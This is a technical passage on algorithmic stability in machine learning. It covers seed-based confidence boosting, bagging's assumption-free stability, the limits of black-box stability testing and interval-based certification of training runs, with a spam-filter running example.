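β ln n ln(1/δ) + M√(ln(1/δ)/n).

The absolute value is inside the mean, so a large positive gap for one seed cannot cancel a large negative gap for another. *Algorithmic Stability I* removes the ln n factor under the same assumption and bounds the root mean square of the gap over seeds. Neither result gives an exponentially small bound on the probability that the seed used is bad.

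To obtain one, Yuan and Li use a version of the confidence boosting described earlier. They run the algorithm K times on the same training data with independent seeds, and keep the run whose training error is closest to its error on the held-out part. By Markov's inequality, a run's gap exceeds e times the mean with probability at most 1/e, so all K runs do so with probability at most e^(−K), which is below one in a million for K = 14. For smooth convex losses and step sizes of order 1/√t, the resulting rate is comparable to the √T/n that Hardt, Recht and Singer obtained for the mean gap.

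With 2,000 held-out examples, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the error estimates for all 14 runs are within 0.066 of the true errors, except with probability one in a million. This requires no stability assumption. Stability adds a guarantee that at least one run has a training error close to its true error. The procedure selects a run based only on the gap between the two, so the selected run may not have the lowest error of the 14.

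### Stability from bagging

Bagging can also stabilize a rule about which nothing is known. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, again average over which example is removed. For any sample and any test point, the prediction may change by more than β with probability at most η. For any underlying rule with outputs between 0 and 1, and in the limit of infinitely many bags, the condition holds whenever

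ηβ² ≥ (1/(4(n − 1))) × p/(1 − p),

where p is the probability that a bag contains a given example.

The proof is short if each example enters a bag independently with probability p, in which case n replaces n − 1. Let Y be the prediction from a random bag, and let I_i be 1 if the bag contains example i and 0 otherwise. The bagged prediction is the mean of Y, and removing example i changes it to the mean of Y over bags without that example. These means differ by the covariance of Y and I_i divided by 1 − p. The I_i are uncorrelated and each has variance p(1 − p), so the squares of these covariances sum to at most p(1 − p) times the variance of Y, which is at most 1/4. The squared changes therefore sum to at most p/(4(1 − p)), however many examples there are, and at most p/(4(1 − p)β²) examples can have an effect above β.

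With n = 10,000 and bags of half the sample, the guarantee for bagging requires ηβ² to be at least 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. This permits β = 0.022 with η = 0.05, or β = 0.01 with η = 0.25. It rules out β = 1/n, which would require η to be at least 2,500, although η is a probability and cannot exceed 1. Soloff and colleagues also construct a rule for which bagging fails when ηβ² is about π times smaller than their guarantee requires, so a better proof could not extend the guarantee to β = 1/n.

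η also cannot be both positive and exponentially small here. It is the fraction of the n examples with a large effect, so it is either 0 or at least 1/n. A guarantee with η = 0 needs β ≥ p, because removing an example can matter only through the bags that contain it. Such a guarantee can reach β = λ/n only if each bag holds at most λ examples. With λ = 3, for example, each filter would train on at most three messages and learn very little.

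Moderately small bags are more useful. Bags of 100 messages drawn from 10,000 give β = 0.01 on every sample, whatever the underlying rule. This is uniform stability with β = 1/√n, so the sharp bound limits the gap to order ln(1/δ)/√n. However, each predictor trains on only 1% of the data.

With larger bags, the guarantee also fails to control the generalization gap, because it holds the test point fixed while the removed example varies. The memorizing filter shows this again, with 30% spam, no recurring messages, and half the sample in each bag. A training message labelled spam scores 1/2, because half the bags contain it, and a new spam message scores 0. If the loss is the distance between the score and the correct label (1 for spam), the training error is 0.15 and the true error is 0.30. Bagging has reduced the gap from 0.30 to 0.15, but the gap still does not shrink as n grows. Soloff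 and colleagues use a similar memorizing rule to show that stability at the training points can fail for every example at once.

The leave-one-out estimate avoids this problem because it tests each message on a predictor trained without it. For bags of half the sample, removing an example changes a prediction by at most 0.005 on average. Putting this into the leave-one-out bound that Elisseeff and colleagues quote for deterministic rules gives a 95% margin of 0.55 at n = 10,000 and 0.17 at n = 1,000,000. These figures assume infinitely many bags. With finitely many, the random choice of bags adds noise, and Soloff and colleagues need roughly as many bags as examples to make that noise comparable to β.

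Unbounded outputs need a further step, such as clipping every prediction to the range of the training labels. Removing an example can change that range only if its label is the largest or the smallest, so clipping adds at most 2/n to η when no extreme label is repeated. The permitted change β then scales with the length of the range.

Soloff and colleagues also measured stability directly. They trained a network with 40 hidden units on 500 simulated examples with 200 features, then removed each example in turn and recorded the change in one fresh prediction. Without bagging, the network slightly exceeded the limit that their theorem guarantees for bagged rules, which is η = 0.05 at β = 0.1. Bagging made it more stable. A deep regression tree was far less stable than the network and met the limit only after bagging. Each measurement used a single sample, so it could not show how the rule behaves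 on rare samples.

### What experiments can certify

Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, asked how much any experiment could show about a rule's stability. They call a rule (β, η)-stable if the probability is at most η that removing one example from a random sample of size n changes the prediction at a fresh input by more than β. A black-box test may run the rule any number of times on real, resampled or invented data, and may use earlier results to choose later runs, but it cannot inspect the code. The test must also be valid, meaning that it certifies stability with probability at most α whenever the rule is not (β, η)-stable for the data distribution.

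Let N be the number of labelled examples available and η* the true exceptional probability. If labels can be any real numbers, a valid test certifies a stable rule with probability at most

α((1 − η*)/(1 − η))^(N/n).

The proof starts with a label value y* that the test has no chance of using. It changes the distribution so that each example has this label with a small probability q, and changes the rule so that its predictions jump whenever y* is in the training data and an example is removed. If (1 − q)^n is just below (1 − η)/(1 − η*), the altered rule is no longer (β, η)-stable. But with probability (1 − q)^N, none of the N available examples has the label y*, and the test then gets exactly the same results as from the original rule. The test may certify the altered rule with probability at most α, so its probability of certifying the original one is at most α/(1 − q)^N, which gives the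 bound.

The table applies this to n = 10,000 and α = 0.05, for a rule whose predictions never change by more than β. The last value of η is the one Kutin's strong theorem requires in the earlier example.

| η to be certified | Highest chance of certification with n examples | Examples needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 263,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0505 | 2.8 million |
| 0.0001 | 0.050005 | 277 million |
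| 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.05 | 9 × 10¹³ |

A test that uses only the training sample is therefore barely better than one that ignores the data and certifies 5% of rules at random. Estimating η instead does not help, because with N = n, any valid 95% upper limit on η exceeds 0.5 with probability at least 90%, even for a perfectly stable rule.

A simple test attains the bound when N/n is a whole number and η is small. It splits the data into N/n separate samples, trains on each with and without one example, and counts how often the prediction at a fresh input changes by a large amount. When N = n, the test needs two training runs, and further runs on resampled or simulated data do not improve it. Kim and Barber found that knowing the rule returns only linear or even constant predictors barely helps, because the trigger is part of the rule that produces the predictor.

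A spam filter has only two labels, so the trigger has to be in the text. Unlabelled messages then count towards N as well, but the bound is otherwise nearly the same. If the number of possible texts is finite, a test could in principle try them all. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, extended the theorem to finite data and limited computation. If the test can use at most B training examples over all its runs, counting repeats, its chance of certifying a randomized rule is at most

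α((1 − η*)/(1 − η))^(B/n),

even with unlimited data. Here the trigger is a set of random seeds, and each run tries only one seed. A similar bound holds for deterministic rules if no single example is very common.

The limit due to scarce data also remains, multiplied by 1/(1 − B/|X|), where |X| is the number of possible inputs. This limit disappears only when the test has enough computation to try nearly all of them. For example, if each message has 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 1.05 million possible inputs. With B equal to one million, the test has nearly enough computation for an exhaustive search, and limited data no longer restricts it. But it can train on only 100 samples of size 10,000, so for η = 0.01 its chance of certifying a perfectly stable rule is at most 0.14. With 100 such features, there are about 10³⁰ possible inputs, far too many to search exhaustively.

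These theorems concern predictions at fresh inputs, and Luo and Barber leave the question open for other notions of stability. However, the same construction extends to CV stability if the altered rule memorizes its training data whenever the trigger is present.

### Certifying a training run

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker avoid the black-box limit by analysing the training computation. They bound β(S), the largest change in loss that replacing any one example in the observed sample S could cause. One version takes this change at the worst test point, and another averages it over fresh test points.

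Abstract Gradient Training replaces each weight with an interval. After every training step, the intervals contain the weights that would result from any sample that differs from S in at most k examples. The method then passes a test point through the network with these intervals, which gives lower and upper bounds on its loss. The intervals always contain the true values but may be much too wide.

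A bound for S alone says nothing about other samples, so they also certify larger values of k. They define

B(S) = the largest value of β(S*) exp(−r d(S, S*)) over all samples S*,

where d(S, S*) is the number of examples in which the two samples differ and r > 0 is chosen in advance. Replacing one example changes each distance by at most 1, so it changes ln B by at most r on every sample. Like Combes's extension, this construction produces a function that satisfies the bounded-differences condition everywhere. McDiarmid's inequality applied to ln B shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

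E gen(S) ≤ B(S) exp(r√(n ln(1/δ)/2) + nr²/8).

With r = 1/√n, the exponential factor is 3.9 at 95% confidence for every n. B itself can increase by a larger factor. If the certified change after k replacements grows as C(k + 1)/n, the final bound is of order C/√n. For n = 500 it is 0.066C, about 33 times the C/n that holds when every sample has that stability.

The certified networks in the experiments were small, and most had one hidden layer of 16 units and were trained on 500 examples. They separated odd from even handwritten digits, animals from vehicles in photographs, and hateful from other posts on Twitter. For the photographs and posts, the inputs were features from larger frozen models, including Gemma-4-E2B and Llama-3.2-1B, whose training the certificates do not cover. Computing bounds for 100 values of k took 2 to 3.5 seconds for 100 training steps. The bounds were orders of magnitude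 smaller than other sound bounds, but they loosened with each added layer. Stronger gradient clipping tightened them. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker caution that a tighter bound may reflect tighter intervals rather than better generalization.

The main theorem bounds the mean gap over samples, not the gap of the particular network that was trained. To bound that network's gap, an appendix applies Bousquet and Elisseeff's argument with a certificate for k = n, which covers every possible training sample. At n = 500 and 95% confidence, the resulting bound is below 1 only if the losses from any two training samples differ by at most about 0.017 at every point, which means the rule hardly learns from its data.

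However, the concentration of ln B gives a weak stability condition with a very small η. For r = 1/√n and the version with the worst test point, with 95% confidence, β(S) exceeds e^(1.22 + u)B(S_obs) on at most a fraction exp(−2u²) of all samples, where S_obs is the observed sample. Setting this fraction to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ makes the bound on β(S) 93 times B(S_obs). If the certified change grows as C(k + 1)/n, β is 0.35C at n = 10,000, but Kutin's theorem needs a β of order 1/n to give a useful margin.
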